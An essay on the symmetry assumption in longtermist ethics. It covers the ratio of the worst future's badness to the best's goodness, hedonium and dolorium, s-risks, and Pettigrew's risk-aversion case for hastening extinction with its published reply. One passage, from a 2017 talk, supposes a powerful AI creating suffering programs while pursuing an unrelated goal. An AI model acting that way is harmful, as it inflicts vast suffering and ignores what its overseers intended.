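# Is the worst possible future as bad as the best is good? Symmetry between value and disvalue

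## What the symmetry assumption says

In ethics, the symmetry assumption is the claim that the worst possible future is as bad as the best possible future is good. It matters most to people who compare ways of improving the very long run. Some of them work to prevent human extinction so that a good future can happen, while others work to prevent futures that contain suffering on a vast scale. Weighing these two kinds of work against each other requires, among other things, an estimate of how bad the worst outcome is relative to how good the best one is. One to one is the simplest ratio, and many people adopt it without much argument. Chi (2024), in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, reports that people often give this symmetry as their reason for not focusing on vast future suffering.

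Comparing how bad one future is with how good another is requires a neutral point, a level of value that is neither good nor bad. For whole futures, the usual convention is to place extinction at that point. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. By extinction they mean that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. On this scale the worst feasible future has value −r, where r is its badness divided by the goodness of the best, and symmetry is the claim that r = 1. For illustration, they compare three moral views, giving the worst feasible future a value of −1 on two of them and −10,000 on the third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad.

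In a note, *No Easy Eutopia* defines the value of a future using a gamble between the best future and extinction. The value is the probability of the best future at which the gamble is exactly as good as having the future in question for certain. If that probability is 0.3, the future is worth 0.3. This method covers futures better than extinction, but a second gamble extends it to the worst future, whose value is −r on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1. If a p chance of the best future, with the worst future otherwise, is exactly as good as certain extinction, then p − (1 − p)r = 0, so r = p/(1 − p). Someone who is indifferent at even odds holds that r = 1, and someone who needs a 6/7 chance of the best future holds that r = 6. All this assumes a moral view that can rank every pair of gambles consistently, which some reasonable views can't do.

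### Four claims under one name

Writers use the word "symmetry" for at least four different claims.

- Equal intensities count equally. If w is how much a unit of suffering counts morally against a unit of happiness of the same intensity and duration, then w = 1.
- A single being's worst state lies as far below the neutral point as its best state lies above it. The span between the two is the being's welfare range.
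- The most efficient way of producing pleasure yields as much per unit of energy as the most efficient way of producing pain. In symbols, H = D.
- The worst whole future is as bad as the best is good, or r = 1.

H and D come from Carl Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Shulman argues that the Sun puts out vastly more energy than goes into life on Earth, and that advanced computers could run minds using much less energy than nervous systems do. A civilisation that spread through the galaxy could therefore produce so much pleasure or pain that all human and animal life would be negligible by comparison. He named hypothetical computing matter organised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and its counterpart for pain "dolorium". H is the pleasure that hedonium yields per joule, and D is the pain that dolorium yields per joule.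 Shulman expects H = D by default, because the evolutionary pressures that shaped animal pain would not constrain whoever designed such matter.

A person can accept H = D and still reject w = 1. An early commenter on Shulman's post granted that the two might be equally efficient but said he would care more about D anyway. Shulman replied that he wanted to separate the empirical and structural facts from how people value them. In his view, traditional utilitarians differ from those who lean towards preventing suffering in the trade they would accept between hedonium and dolorium.

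It is easy to slide from one claim to the other. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* reconstructs a common argument that does so: the best possible pleasure and the worst possible suffering should be equally intense, and therefore a moral symmetry holds between them. The "therefore" needs w = 1 as a further premise, and no discovery about intensities could supply it. (Even the premise about intensity assumes that a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain can share a scale, which Knutsson (2017) doubts in a reply to Shulman.)

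### From the parts to the ratio

On an additive view the claims fit together in one line of arithmetic. Suppose that the value of a future is the total pleasure in it minus w times the total pain. The best future turns all the resources it uses into hedonium and contains no pain, so its goodness is H times those resources. The worst future turns everything it uses into dolorium and contains no pleasure, so its badness is w times D times the resources it uses. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

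r = w × (D/H) × (resources used in the worst future / resources used in the best).

Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 joules to spend, hedonium yields 10 units of pleasure per joule, and dolorium yields 10 units of pain per joule. If both kinds of unit count equally, the best future is worth +10,000 and the worst −10,000. Every factor is 1, so r is 1 whatever the size of the budget, which cancels out.

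Now suppose dolorium yields 20 units of pain per joule, so D/H = 2, and each unit of pain counts three times as much as a unit of pleasure, so w = 3. The best future is still worth +10,000. The worst contains 20,000 units of pain and is worth −60,000, so r = 6. Because the factors multiply, two fairly moderate asymmetries produce a large one in the ratio.

The factors can also cancel out. If w is still 3 and D/H is still 2, but the worst future uses only a sixth of the resources that the best one uses, then r is 1 again. So someone can believe that the worst future is exactly as bad as the best is good without believing that pleasure and pain are equal in any respect. In practice, though, most people who assume r = 1 seem to do so because they assume that every factor is 1.

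Whether the two futures use equal resources depends on what "possible" means. If it means physically possible, both futures can use the same stars and the last factor is 1. But Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future more narrowly, as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mirror-image definition would put the worst feasible future at the 0.01st percentile, and even that future might use only part of its energy to produce suffering, if almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake. In that case r could be below 1 even if w = 1 and H = D.

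A single being's welfare range affects the comparison through D/H. The pain that dolorium yields per joule is the intensity of the pain multiplied by the amount of experience a joule can sustain, and the same holds for pleasure. If one kind of mind produced both most efficiently, and used as much energy in agony as in bliss, D/H would be the intensity of its worst state divided by the intensity of its best. But the best mind for producing pain may differ from the best one for producing pleasure, so whether the human range is lopsided or symmetrical doesn't settle whether H = D.

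The arithmetic so far has assumed hedonism about well-being, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for an individual and pain the only thing bad. Pummer (2017) contrasts this with pluralism, on which at least two types of thing are good in themselves for individuals, such as knowledge or friendship alongside pleasure. A pluralist can keep the formula but has to replace H with value per joule, meaning the most value of any kind that a joule can produce, and D with disvalue per joule. The separate factor w then drops out, because a friendship has no intensity to match against that of a pain, and any weighing of goods against bads has to be built into those two quantities. For a pluralist, r = 1 is a claim about the best mixture of goods and the worst mixture of bads, so an equality between pleasure and pain would not settle whether it is true.

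On some views, no number fits the formula. Andreas Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (2022) sets out an argument, from premises that many people find plausible, that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it. If that is right, no finite w exists for suffering of that depth. On a minimalist view of value, where nothing is better than the absence of bads, the best future is worth no more than an empty one, so dividing by its goodness makes no sense.

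### How bad an outcome is and how likely it is

The ratio r compares the sizes of two outcomes, not their probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best future has a 10% chance, the worst has a 1% chance, and every other future has a value near zero. If r = 1, the expected value of the future is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 times the value of the best future. If r = 6, it is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, which is still positive. So a person can think the worst future is much worse than the best is good and still be an optimist. A commenter made this point against Chi, who agreed that the post was only about the range of possible outcomes, not the expected value.

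An extinction risk is a risk that humanity or its successors cease to exist, which would leave the future near zero in value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves treats extinction as one useful concept among several, because analysts worry at least as much about outcomes that would be similarly bad without extinction. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. This definition comes from the Foundational Research Institute's talk *S-risks* (2017), which classifies risks by scope (how many beings they affect) and severity (how bad things get for each). By definition, s-risks are the worst risks in both scope and severity. The speaker warned that preventing them isn't necessarily the best thing to do, since that also depends on how probable they are, how far anyone can reduce them, and how many people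 are already trying.

An s-risk also doesn't have to end in the worst possible future. The talk's example is a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If both are as concentrated as they can be, then on the scale above, with r = 1, this universe is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, half as good as the best future. With r = 6 it is worth 0.75 − 1.5 = −0.75, much worse than extinction. At r = 3 it is worth 0, the same as extinction. Two people who agree on every fact about such a future could therefore disagree about whether it is better or worse than extinction, because they disagree about r.

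### The Asymmetry in population ethics

Philosophers also use the name "the Asymmetry" for a view about creating people. Thomas (2019) states it in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* as the view that we ought to avoid creating additional bad lives but are not required to create additional good ones. This is a view about what people ought to do, and it leaves open how good the best lives are. A couple may have no duty to conceive a child who would live in bliss, even if that bliss would be exactly as good for the child as the worst torment would be bad. Conversely, someone may think we have strong reasons to create happy people and still put r at 6.

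The two are connected, however, if the Asymmetry is read as a stronger claim about value, that adding a happy life makes the world no better. Nearly everyone in a vast good future would be someone who does not exist yet, so on this reading their happiness adds nothing. The goodness of the best future then shrinks towards zero, and r grows without limit.

### Symmetry in estimates of welfare ranges

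Research on animal welfare also relies on the assumption. The research group Rethink Priorities has estimated the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species relative to the human range, so that charities can compare helping chickens with helping people. Bob Fischer, who wrote up the results, says "we assume that humans' welfare range is symmetrical around the neutral point". He makes the assumption for simplicity and offers no evidence that it is true.

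Fischer's symmetry assumption is narrower than it sounds. To convert animal welfare into human terms, he takes the "best" human state to be the average welfare of an average person in full health, which he presumes is lower than the most intense pleasure people can feel. The "worst" state is the negative of that figure. Read literally, this puts the worst torture no further below neutral than ordinary good health is above it, which is much harder to believe than a symmetry between agony and ecstasy.

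Fischer says that the assumption doesn't affect the estimated ranges, only how they are used, and his example supports this. In it, the human range runs from −50 to 50 and the chicken range from −5 to 5. He supposes that moving a hen from a conventional cage to a cage-free system takes her from halfway down the negative part of her range to a quarter of the way down, from −2.5 to −1.25. The gain of 1.25 is 2.5% of the positive part of the human range, so the move is worth 0.025 DALYs (disability-adjusted life years, here equivalent to years of healthy human life) per hen per year.

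Fischer then sets the human range at 0 to 100 and the chicken range at −9 to 1. The chicken range is still a tenth of the human one, but he puts the value of the same reform at 0.225 DALYs, nine times as much. His endpoints actually give 0.0225, since a quarter of 9 is 2.25, which is then divided by 100. That is slightly less than before, because the positive part of the human range has doubled. If humans stay at −50 to 50 and only the chicken's neutral point moves, with its total range unchanged, the value of the reform is 0.045 DALYs, 1.8 times the original figure.

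Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* uses symmetry as a premise. Fischer imagines a man under extreme torture who still has friends, knowledge and meaningful work, and judges that these goods do not lift his life above neutral. They must then be worth less than the negative part of his range of pleasure and pain. If that range is symmetrical, the negative part is half of it, so counting the other goods can enlarge the whole range by a factor of at most 1.5. Fischer later raises this limit to 3, to allow for goods that torture destroys and for bads other than pain. Without symmetry, the bound of 1.5 could be different. If the man's worst pain were six times as far from neutral as his best pleasure, the negative part would be six sevenths of the range and the bound would rise to about 1.86.

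## How symmetry limits the weight given to suffering risks

Set the value of extinction at 0, the best future at B and the worst at −rB. Suppose again that a surviving humanity has a 10% chance of the best future and a 1% chance of the worst, and that every other future is worth about zero. The expected value of survival is then

0.10B − 0.01rB.

At r = 1, the expected value of survival is 0.09B, as before, so survival is well worth having. At r = 10, the two terms cancel and the expected value is zero. At r = 100, it is −0.9B, so extinction is much better in expectation, even though the best future is still ten times as likely as the worst.

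The same reasoning works for any probabilities. If the best future has value B and probability p, and the worst has value −rB and probability q, the expected value of survival is pB − qrB. This is positive only if the best future is more than r times as likely as the worst. Under symmetry, r is 1, so someone who thinks survival is worth having only has to believe that the best future is likelier than the worst. If r is 1,000, they have to believe it is over 1,000 times likelier, which is a lot to claim about events that nobody has ever observed.

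This rule leaves out the futures in between, so a person can be right about the two extremes and still be badly wrong about the value of survival. If the other 89% were worth 0.1B on average, they would add 0.089B and raise the break-even value of r from 10 to 18.9. If they were worth −0.1B on average, the break-even value would fall to 1.1.

### What a percentage point is worth

A donor or researcher usually wants to know which risk to work on, and the value of survival isn't enough to decide that. They also need to compare the gains from reducing each risk. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst future to extinction gains 0.01rB. Moving one percentage point from extinction to survival gains 0.01 × (0.10 − 0.01r)B, which is a hundredth of the value of the survival gamble.

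| r | Value of survival | One point moved from the worst future to extinction | One point moved from extinction to survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09B | 0.01B | 0.0009B |
| 5 | 0.05B | 0.05B | 0.0005B |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1B | 0 |
| 100 | −0.9B | 1B | −0.009B |

Even if the worst future is as bad as the best is good (r = 1), lowering the probability of the worst future by one percentage point is worth about 11 times as much as raising the probability of survival by one point. The first change makes an extremely bad outcome less likely, while the second mostly adds probability to futures worth about zero.

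Symmetry limits how much can be gained by preventing the worst future. Moving a percentage point of probability from the worst future to extinction gains r times as much as moving one from a neutral future to the best. At r = 1 those gains are equal, so work against the worst future can do more good than work towards the best only by shifting more probability. Symmetry also limits the total gain. At r = 1, eliminating the worst future raises the value of survival from 0.09B to 0.10B, an improvement of one ninth. At r = 100, eliminating it raises that value from −0.9B to 0.10B.

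Comparing risks by percentage point can also be misleading about effort, because a small risk has few points to remove. Suppose extinction has a 20% chance, which leaves the worst future with a 0.8% chance overall. Cutting the extinction risk by a tenth removes two percentage points, while cutting the risk of the worst future by a tenth removes only 0.08 points. At r = 1, the first cut gains 0.0018B and the second 0.0008B, so preventing extinction now gains more than twice as much. At r = 2, each cut gains 0.0016B. With these figures, preventing extinction gains more only if r is below 2, so setting r at 1 for convenience decides the comparison in its favor.

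### The 2017 exchange

The likelihood of the bad outcomes matters just as much. In the 2017 talk by the Foundational Research Institute, the speaker argued that suffering risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by artificial intelligence. He agreed that hardly anyone would build a system to create suffering. But he expected suffering to arise by accident, for instance if people created huge numbers of sentient programs that couldn't communicate their distress, or if a powerful AI used programs that suffered to pursue an unrelated goal. He also expected it to arise from conflict, where one side might cause suffering as a tactic even though both sides dislike it.

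This claim about probability doesn't apply to the worst possible future. If suffering is a by-product, most of the resources go to something else, so the outcome is much less bad than −rB. Combining the probability of accidental suffering with the badness of the worst possible future overstates the risk, because it treats a fairly likely outcome as if it were the most extreme one.

The talk set off a long argument on the forum LessWrong. One commenter wrote that a suffering catastrophe could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, and concluded that people should focus on suffering risks. Nothing can be a million times worse than extinction if extinction has value 0, so the commenter probably meant a million times worse than losing the good future that would otherwise have followed. If that future is the best one, the commenter was putting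 r at about a million.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he didn't accept the ratio of a million, partly because an average of possible ratios can be huge when the ratio of the averages is modest (the two-envelopes problem). But he agreed that anyone who did accept it should worry mainly about suffering, because he didn't think suffering risks were improbable and intractable enough to offset a ratio that large. He guessed that they were about 100 times less likely than the risks people usually worked on, and that the available direct interventions were perhaps 10 times less effective.

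Those two guesses put the break-even ratio at 100 × 10 = 1,000. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance and a suffering catastrophe a 0.1% chance. An effort that cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth lowers it by one percentage point. The same effort cuts the risk of a suffering catastrophe by a hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. The gains are 0.01B and 0.00001rB, which are equal when r = 1,000. Work on suffering is worth a thousandth as much as work on extinction if r = 1, and a thousand times as much if r = 1,000,000.

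This threshold of 1,000 assumes that extinction means losing the best future. If survival is on average worth only a tenth as much as the best future, the threshold drops to 100. The threshold also assumes that survival is worth having. Christiano's guesses don't establish this, because he compares suffering catastrophes with extinction and leaves out how likely the best future is.

Christiano's guesses were about direct interventions, and he thought the most promising was making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion. He considered research into suffering risks, including the search for better interventions, much more attractive than anything already available. He thought it probably deserved some resources even from people who weigh suffering against pleasure in a more ordinary way. This fits the arithmetic, because the factor of 10 for effectiveness reflects what people know how to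 do. Research could shrink that factor, so someone with a modest r has a reason to find out whether it will.

The commenter who had proposed the million later explained why they changed their mind. They used to think it was fine to ignore suffering risks because extinction was much more likely. They now pictured the possible results of building a superintelligent AI as a mostly flat plain, where everyone dies, with a tall, narrow peak representing success and a far deeper pit around it. They said the right comparison was between the pit and the peak, and that they would prefer the plain if the pit was likelier than the peak. This picture illustrates the break-even rule. The plain has value zero, so its size doesn't affect whether survival is a good bet, but it does affect what to work on, because a bigger plain means more extinction risk to remove.

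Another participant stated a version of the rule that covers mixed futures as well as extreme ones. A person should support work against extinction in general if and only if their exchange rate between suffering and happiness is lower than the ratio of happiness to suffering they expect in the future. Suppose they expect N units of happiness for every unit of suffering, and each unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness. The net value per unit of suffering is then N − w, so survival is good if N is greater than w. Someone who expects 50 units of happiness per unit of suffering should want humanity to survive if w is 10 but not if w is 100. In the talk's universe, which is three quarters happiness and one quarter suffering, N is 3.

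The rule avoids the need to estimate the chance of a perfect or perfectly terrible future, but it requires estimating the expected totals, which is about as hard. The participant who proposed it admitted that it was simplistic. Among other things, it ignores how tractable and neglected each problem is, the user's uncertainty about their own values, and the benefits of cooperating with people who hold different values.

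Another objection from the thread is that both rules treat survival as a single gamble that we must accept or refuse now. A civilisation that survives can keep thinking, and change course if it concludes that its continuation does more harm than good, whereas extinction removes that choice. Christiano agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could easily justify waiting. But he didn't think the argument worked for someone committed to caring only about suffering, because he thought almost all suffering risks arise from some civilisations hating suffering. Threatening to create suffering is useful only against someone who minds it, so adding another civilisation that minds could make matters worse.

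Another weakness in the case for waiting is that the option of stopping later is valuable only if the people or systems in control by then would want to use it. In the worst futures, they presumably would not. Waiting therefore protects most against futures that are bad because of a mistake about values that someone could later discover, and least against the worst futures, which are the ones r measures.

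### Symmetric values with an aversion to risk

All these calculations multiply each value by its probability and add the results. Someone who uses a different rule for handling risk can accept r = 1 and still give the worst future most of the weight.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) develops this point into an argument against longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and to improve the lives in it. He begins with a birdwatcher who gets the same amount of pleasure from every new species. She can visit one reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under expected utility theory, she should gamble, since she would see 50 on average. Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to take the 49.

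To allow for such choices he uses risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. It adds a risk function R, which turns probabilities into weights. The weight of an outcome is

R(chance of doing at least as well) − R(chance of doing better).

If R(x) = x, each outcome's weight is its probability. If R(x) = xᵏ with k above 1, bad outcomes get more weight than their probabilities and good ones get less.

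In the running example, with r = 1 and k = 1.5, the best future's weight falls from 0.10 to about 0.032, and the worst future's rises from 0.01 to about 0.015. Survival is then worth about 0.017B, less than a fifth of the earlier 0.09B. At k = 2 the weights are 0.01 and 0.02, and survival is worth about −0.01B, so a person this risk-averse would prefer extinction even though the values of the two futures are still exactly symmetrical.

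Pettigrew's own model has much smaller probabilities and much larger values. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, and non-existence has value zero. In the long happy future, 10 billion people live at this level for a billion years, which gives a value of 10¹⁹. He explicitly assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, and gives the long miserable future a value of −10¹⁹, so r is 1. A long but mediocre future, or a shorter happy one, is worth 10¹¹, and extinction within the century is worth 10⁴.

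He then supposes that extinction has a 1 in 100 chance, the long happy future 1 in 100,000, and the long miserable one 1 in 10 million, with nearly all the rest going to the mediocre futures. A donor can do nothing, give to a charity that makes extinction less likely, or give to an imaginary charity that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Each charity changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. The first charity raises expected utility by about a billion units, and the second lowers it by about the same amount. Because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, giving to the first charity would have the highest expected utility until r reached roughly 100.

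At k = 1.5 the order reverses, with the peaceful end first, doing nothing second, and preventing extinction last. The long happy future has a weight of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ and the long miserable one a weight of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the miserable future counts nearly five times as much even though it is a hundred times less likely. An expected-utility maximiser would need an r of about 470 to weigh the two futures this way. Symmetry therefore limits the weight of the worst future only for people who are neutral about risk.

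Most of the change comes from the happy future, whose weight is about a 316th of its probability. The miserable future's weight is only one and a half times its probability.

Pettigrew describes this as moderate risk aversion. At k = 1.5, the birdwatcher would value an even chance of 100 new species about as much as a certain 35. But her attitude to even chances doesn't determine her attitude to chances of 1 in 100,000. The risk function R(x) = 0.41x + 0.59x² also makes the gamble worth about 35 species, but it gives the long happy future about 26 times the weight of the long miserable one, and preventing extinction is again the better option. So the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of R at tiny probabilities, where most people have no considered attitude to risk.

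Pettigrew does test other changes to the model. When k is 1.5 or more, the result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction. It also holds under some asymmetries that favour the optimist. The happy future might contain art and science whose value has no counterpart in the miserable one, which would push r below 1. At k = 1.5, the peaceful end still ranks first if these goods make the happy future 2.5 times as valuable (r = 0.4). At k = 1.6, it ranks first even if they make it 8 times as valuable (r = 0.125).

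The result is less secure if both charities also spend some of the money on making any surviving future better. At k = 1.5, even a small share spent this way makes preventing extinction the better choice, though for a somewhat more risk-averse donor the share would have to be larger.

So far the argument addresses only risk-averse donors. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with a case about mountaineers. A leader is roped to seven others and must decide whether to climb a dangerous stretch, but she can't consult them. If she falls, the whole group will be badly hurt. All eight agree about how good the summit would be, how bad the injuries would be and how likely each is, but three are risk-averse enough to want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, although the majority would go on. He infers that when a choice could harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk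 and give extra weight to the cautious ones. Most people are fairly risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too. If he is right, even a risk-neutral donor should choose on their behalf as a risk-averse person would.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on the conclusion. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject the moral theory the model assumes, and Pettigrew says he does not know what to conclude.

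### The reply in The Monist

*The Monist* published Pettigrew's paper in 2024. In the same issue, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, disputed both that we have a duty to adopt other people's attitudes to risk and that risk aversion supports hastening extinction.

They see little reason to defer to someone's attitude to risk unless we are acting as that person's legal proxy or elected representative. If the attitude is only a personal judgement about how to pursue one's goals, we learn nothing from it about what is good for the person. If it does reflect what is good for them, a problem arises. Suppose Ann and Bob have preferences that Buchak's theory allows. Each prefers a guaranteed small benefit to a gamble that is better on average but has a 1% chance of yielding nothing. Each also prefers a 1% chance of a large benefit to a 2% chance of a small one.

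Under the first policy, Ann gets the certain small benefit and Bob gets the 1% chance of the large one. Under the second, Ann gets the gamble and Bob gets the 2% chance of the small benefit. Both prefer the first policy. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh arrange the chances so that either policy has a 1% chance of giving one person a large benefit and the other a small one, and a 99% chance of giving one person a small benefit and the other nothing. The policies differ only in who gets what, which should not matter to an impartial policymaker. The reply favors denying that preferences about risk reflect what is good for people, which removes one reason for deferring to those preferences.

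Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the mountaineer case better than Pettigrew's principle does. The duty also fits cases that the principle handles badly. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know how the patient feels about risk in general.

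Deferring to future people is harder still, because our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes they will have. Suppose a woman can have a child in her twenties who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait until her thirties and have a different child, who will certainly be fairly satisfied but will grow up to love risk. Whichever she chooses, the resulting child's attitude to risk will imply that she chose wrongly, since caution supports waiting and love of risk supports having the first child.

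Pettigrew anticipated some trouble here and proposed that we should at least be cautious if every population we might create would be cautious overall. According to the reply, this condition is unlikely to hold, and similar puzzles arise when the possible populations are cautious to different degrees. Mogensen, in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, also rejects the claim that respect for future people's attitudes requires caution. He argues that no known way of combining people's interests both gives acceptable results when the size and membership of the population can vary and fits a plausible ideal of respect for other people's attitudes to risk.

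None of this helps a donor who is personally risk-averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that hastening extinction is still a poor way for such a donor to prevent a long miserable future. Working directly on possible causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming, may be more effective. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to replace miserable futures with mediocre or happy ones than with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. And since people are unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, the realistic ways of hastening extinction are things like war and engineered disease. These could fail to kill everyone and leave the survivors in a worse world, raising the risk the donor wanted to lower.

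This is a strong reply to the practical advice, but it doesn't challenge the underlying valuation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede in a note that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the only options. They don't dispute symmetry either. In their example, a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0.

A two-planet example shows that being averse to risk is different from giving suffering extra weight. Suppose there is a 70% chance that civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet both become utopias, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias. Humanity can end itself now, or it can wait for a technology that would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet before ending itself. The technology has a 50% chance of being feasible. With R(x) = x², leaving both planets alone is worth −4 and having both extinct is worth 0, so a risk-averse person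 would prefer both to be extinct. Yet ending humanity now is worth −2, while waiting for the technology is worth −15.5.

Someone who maximises expected value and sets r at 3 would also prefer both planets empty, because a dystopia counts as −300 and the gamble on each planet is worth 70 − 90 = −20. But this person would wait rather than end humanity now. Ending humanity now leaves the other planet's gamble in place, with an expected value of −20, while waiting gives an even chance of preventing that gamble and so has an expected value of −10.

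## The view that the extremes are equal

Every calculation so far has taken r as given, but setting it at 1 requires a reason. The usual one is Shulman's argument that pain and pleasure should take equal resources to produce. This argument covers only one part of r, the ratio D/H. But if D/H is far from 1, r can equal 1 only if some other asymmetry cancels the difference, which would be quite a coincidence.

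### Shulman's argument

Shulman wrote *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient* for utilitarians who judge the future by adding up its pleasure and subtracting its pain. He begins by simplifying the sum. Next to hedonium and dolorium, even advanced computers doing other work would be orders of magnitude less important, so the value of the future is roughly

H × (expected energy spent on hedonium) − D × (expected energy spent on dolorium).

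As an invented example, suppose a civilisation spends a million joules. It puts 1% into hedonium and 0.5% into dolorium, each yielding 10 units per joule. The rest goes to computing that is very slightly unpleasant, at 0.001 units of pain per joule. The hedonium produces 100,000 units of pleasure, the dolorium 50,000 units of pain, and everything else only 985 units of pain. Shulman's formula gives +50,000 and the full sum gives +49,015, so the simplification changes the result by only about 2%.

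Shulman also says that, to the extent that pain and pleasure require the ability to reflect on a feeling, remember it and let it guide decisions, these requirements are similar for both. A designer who had built a mind that could dwell on its own bliss would therefore have done much of the work of building one that could dwell on its own agony.

He then sets aside the evidence from animals. An animal's pains and pleasures steer its behaviour, so their strength and frequency depend on what helped its ancestors to reproduce. An animal with more things to avoid than to approach may well feel more pain than pleasure. Hedonium and dolorium don't have to steer behaviour, and the feeling in each is as great as the designer can make it. Shulman also attributes the weakness of human pleasures, compared with the worst human pains, to reproduction, and sets that evidence aside too. He sees no problem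 with the idea of pleasures so intense that a life combining them with great pains would be satisfying on balance, so his default is H = D.

He concludes from this that the future looks good to this kind of utilitarian if the expected quantity of hedonium is moderately higher than that of dolorium. Even weak benevolence might achieve this, and so might self-interest, since some agents might turn themselves into hedonium or create copies of themselves that are hedonium.

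The conclusion also assumes that w = 1. Someone who gives pain three times the weight of pleasure needs more than three times as much hedonium as dolorium to reach the same conclusion, and weak benevolence might not produce that much.

One commenter on the post accepted the symmetry but doubted that either substance would exist in large amounts. If civilisations compete for resources, those that spend energy on bliss will tend to lose out to those that spend it on reproducing. If the shares of hedonium and dolorium in the example were a hundredth as large, they would produce 1,000 units of pleasure and 500 of pain. The slightly unpleasant computing would then produce about 1,000 units of pain, for a total of about −500. The future would be bad on balance even though H still equals D and there is still twice as much hedonium as dolorium.

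The same commenter thought that the two quantities would rise and fall together, because hedonium is most likely where powerful groups care about pleasure and pain, and those groups are also the ones worth threatening with dolorium. Another comment asked whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. Nobody on the thread replied, and H = D doesn't help to answer the question, which depends on how people will behave rather than on what matter can do.

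Competition is also a reason not to set aside the evidence from animals entirely. Magnus Vinding, who wrote the Center for Reducing Suffering reply to this argument, points out that extremely intense suffering seems to have been adaptive for animals. If the future is highly competitive, it might be adaptive for artificial minds too. This is a good reason to doubt that future minds in general will feel pleasures as strong as their pains. It doesn't bear on H and D, which describe what a designer could achieve without constraints.

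Shulman returned to the subject with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), which separates two ways in which engineered minds might have better lives than ours. First, they might spend more time in the pleasant states that humans already know. Hunger limits the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance wear down most other rewards, but a designer could loosen these limits. Second, they might have more intense pleasures than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom call this more speculative, but they think engineers could make minds whose pleasures are as rewarding as the worst torments are punishing. They add that misery beyond human experience might be possible too, so removing the evolved limits could make both extremes more intense.

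### Which parts of suffering have a mirror image

Shulman makes the point about similar requirements in one sentence. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, goes into much more detail. He lists what happens in the brain and body during suffering and during happiness, then writes a dialogue in which a defender and a critic of symmetry debate whether each process in one is a process in the other with its sign reversed. The table gives most of his list, and its last column follows the dialogue.

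| Component | In suffering | In happiness | Clean reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence (the brain's assessment of a state as good or bad) | Painful | Pleasurable | Yes |
| Learning | Less inclined to repeat the action | More inclined to repeat it | Yes |
| Memory | Strong traumatic memories | Strong joyful memories | Yes |
| Thoughts and planning | How awful this is, and how to stop it | How wonderful this is, and how to prolong it | Yes |
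| Behaviour | Avoiding | Seeking | Disputed |
| Hormones | Stress hormones | Different hormones | No |
| Physiology | Faster heartbeat, wider pupils, higher blood sugar | Presumably somewhat different effects | No |

The critic says that avoiding and seeking are different kinds of impulse. The defender replies that one amounts to "make it stop" and the other to "make it continue", which look like opposites. The defender concedes that suffering and happiness differ in their hormones and physiology, but doubts that these account for most of what makes suffering bad or happiness good. The concession matters little for hedonium and dolorium, since a computer has neither hormones nor a body. It would matter more if bodily panic were a large part of what makes agony so bad. A designer of dolorium would then simulate the panic, and a designer of hedonium would need to find something that adds as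 much to happiness.

Tomasik concludes that many of the components could have counterparts, though certainly not all. His agreement gives the view some support because he has no wish to play down suffering. He thinks no amount of happiness can make up for extreme torture, but he bases this on a moral priority and rejects the claim that extreme suffering is inherently stronger than extreme happiness.

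Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had drawn up similar lists in *From Pain to Suffering* (2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*. He notes that pain focuses attention on a part of the body, makes it hard to think about anything else, drives a person away from its cause, makes them want the state to end, and teaches them not to repeat what they did. Pleasure also focuses attention and crowds out other thoughts, but it draws the person closer to its cause, makes them want the state to last, and teaches them to repeat what they did. Minsky infers that the two could use some of the same machinery. If so, a designer could turn one into the other by changing a few settings.

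But Minsky distinguishes pain from suffering, and his account of suffering is harder to reverse. Brief or mild pain may not bother anyone much. Severe, lasting pain sets off what he calls a cascade, in which the demand to get rid of it takes over more and more of the mind and shuts down its other plans. The person becomes frustrated, ashamed of being a burden, and afraid of what will happen next. Minsky suggests that much of the torment comes from losing the freedom to choose what to think about.

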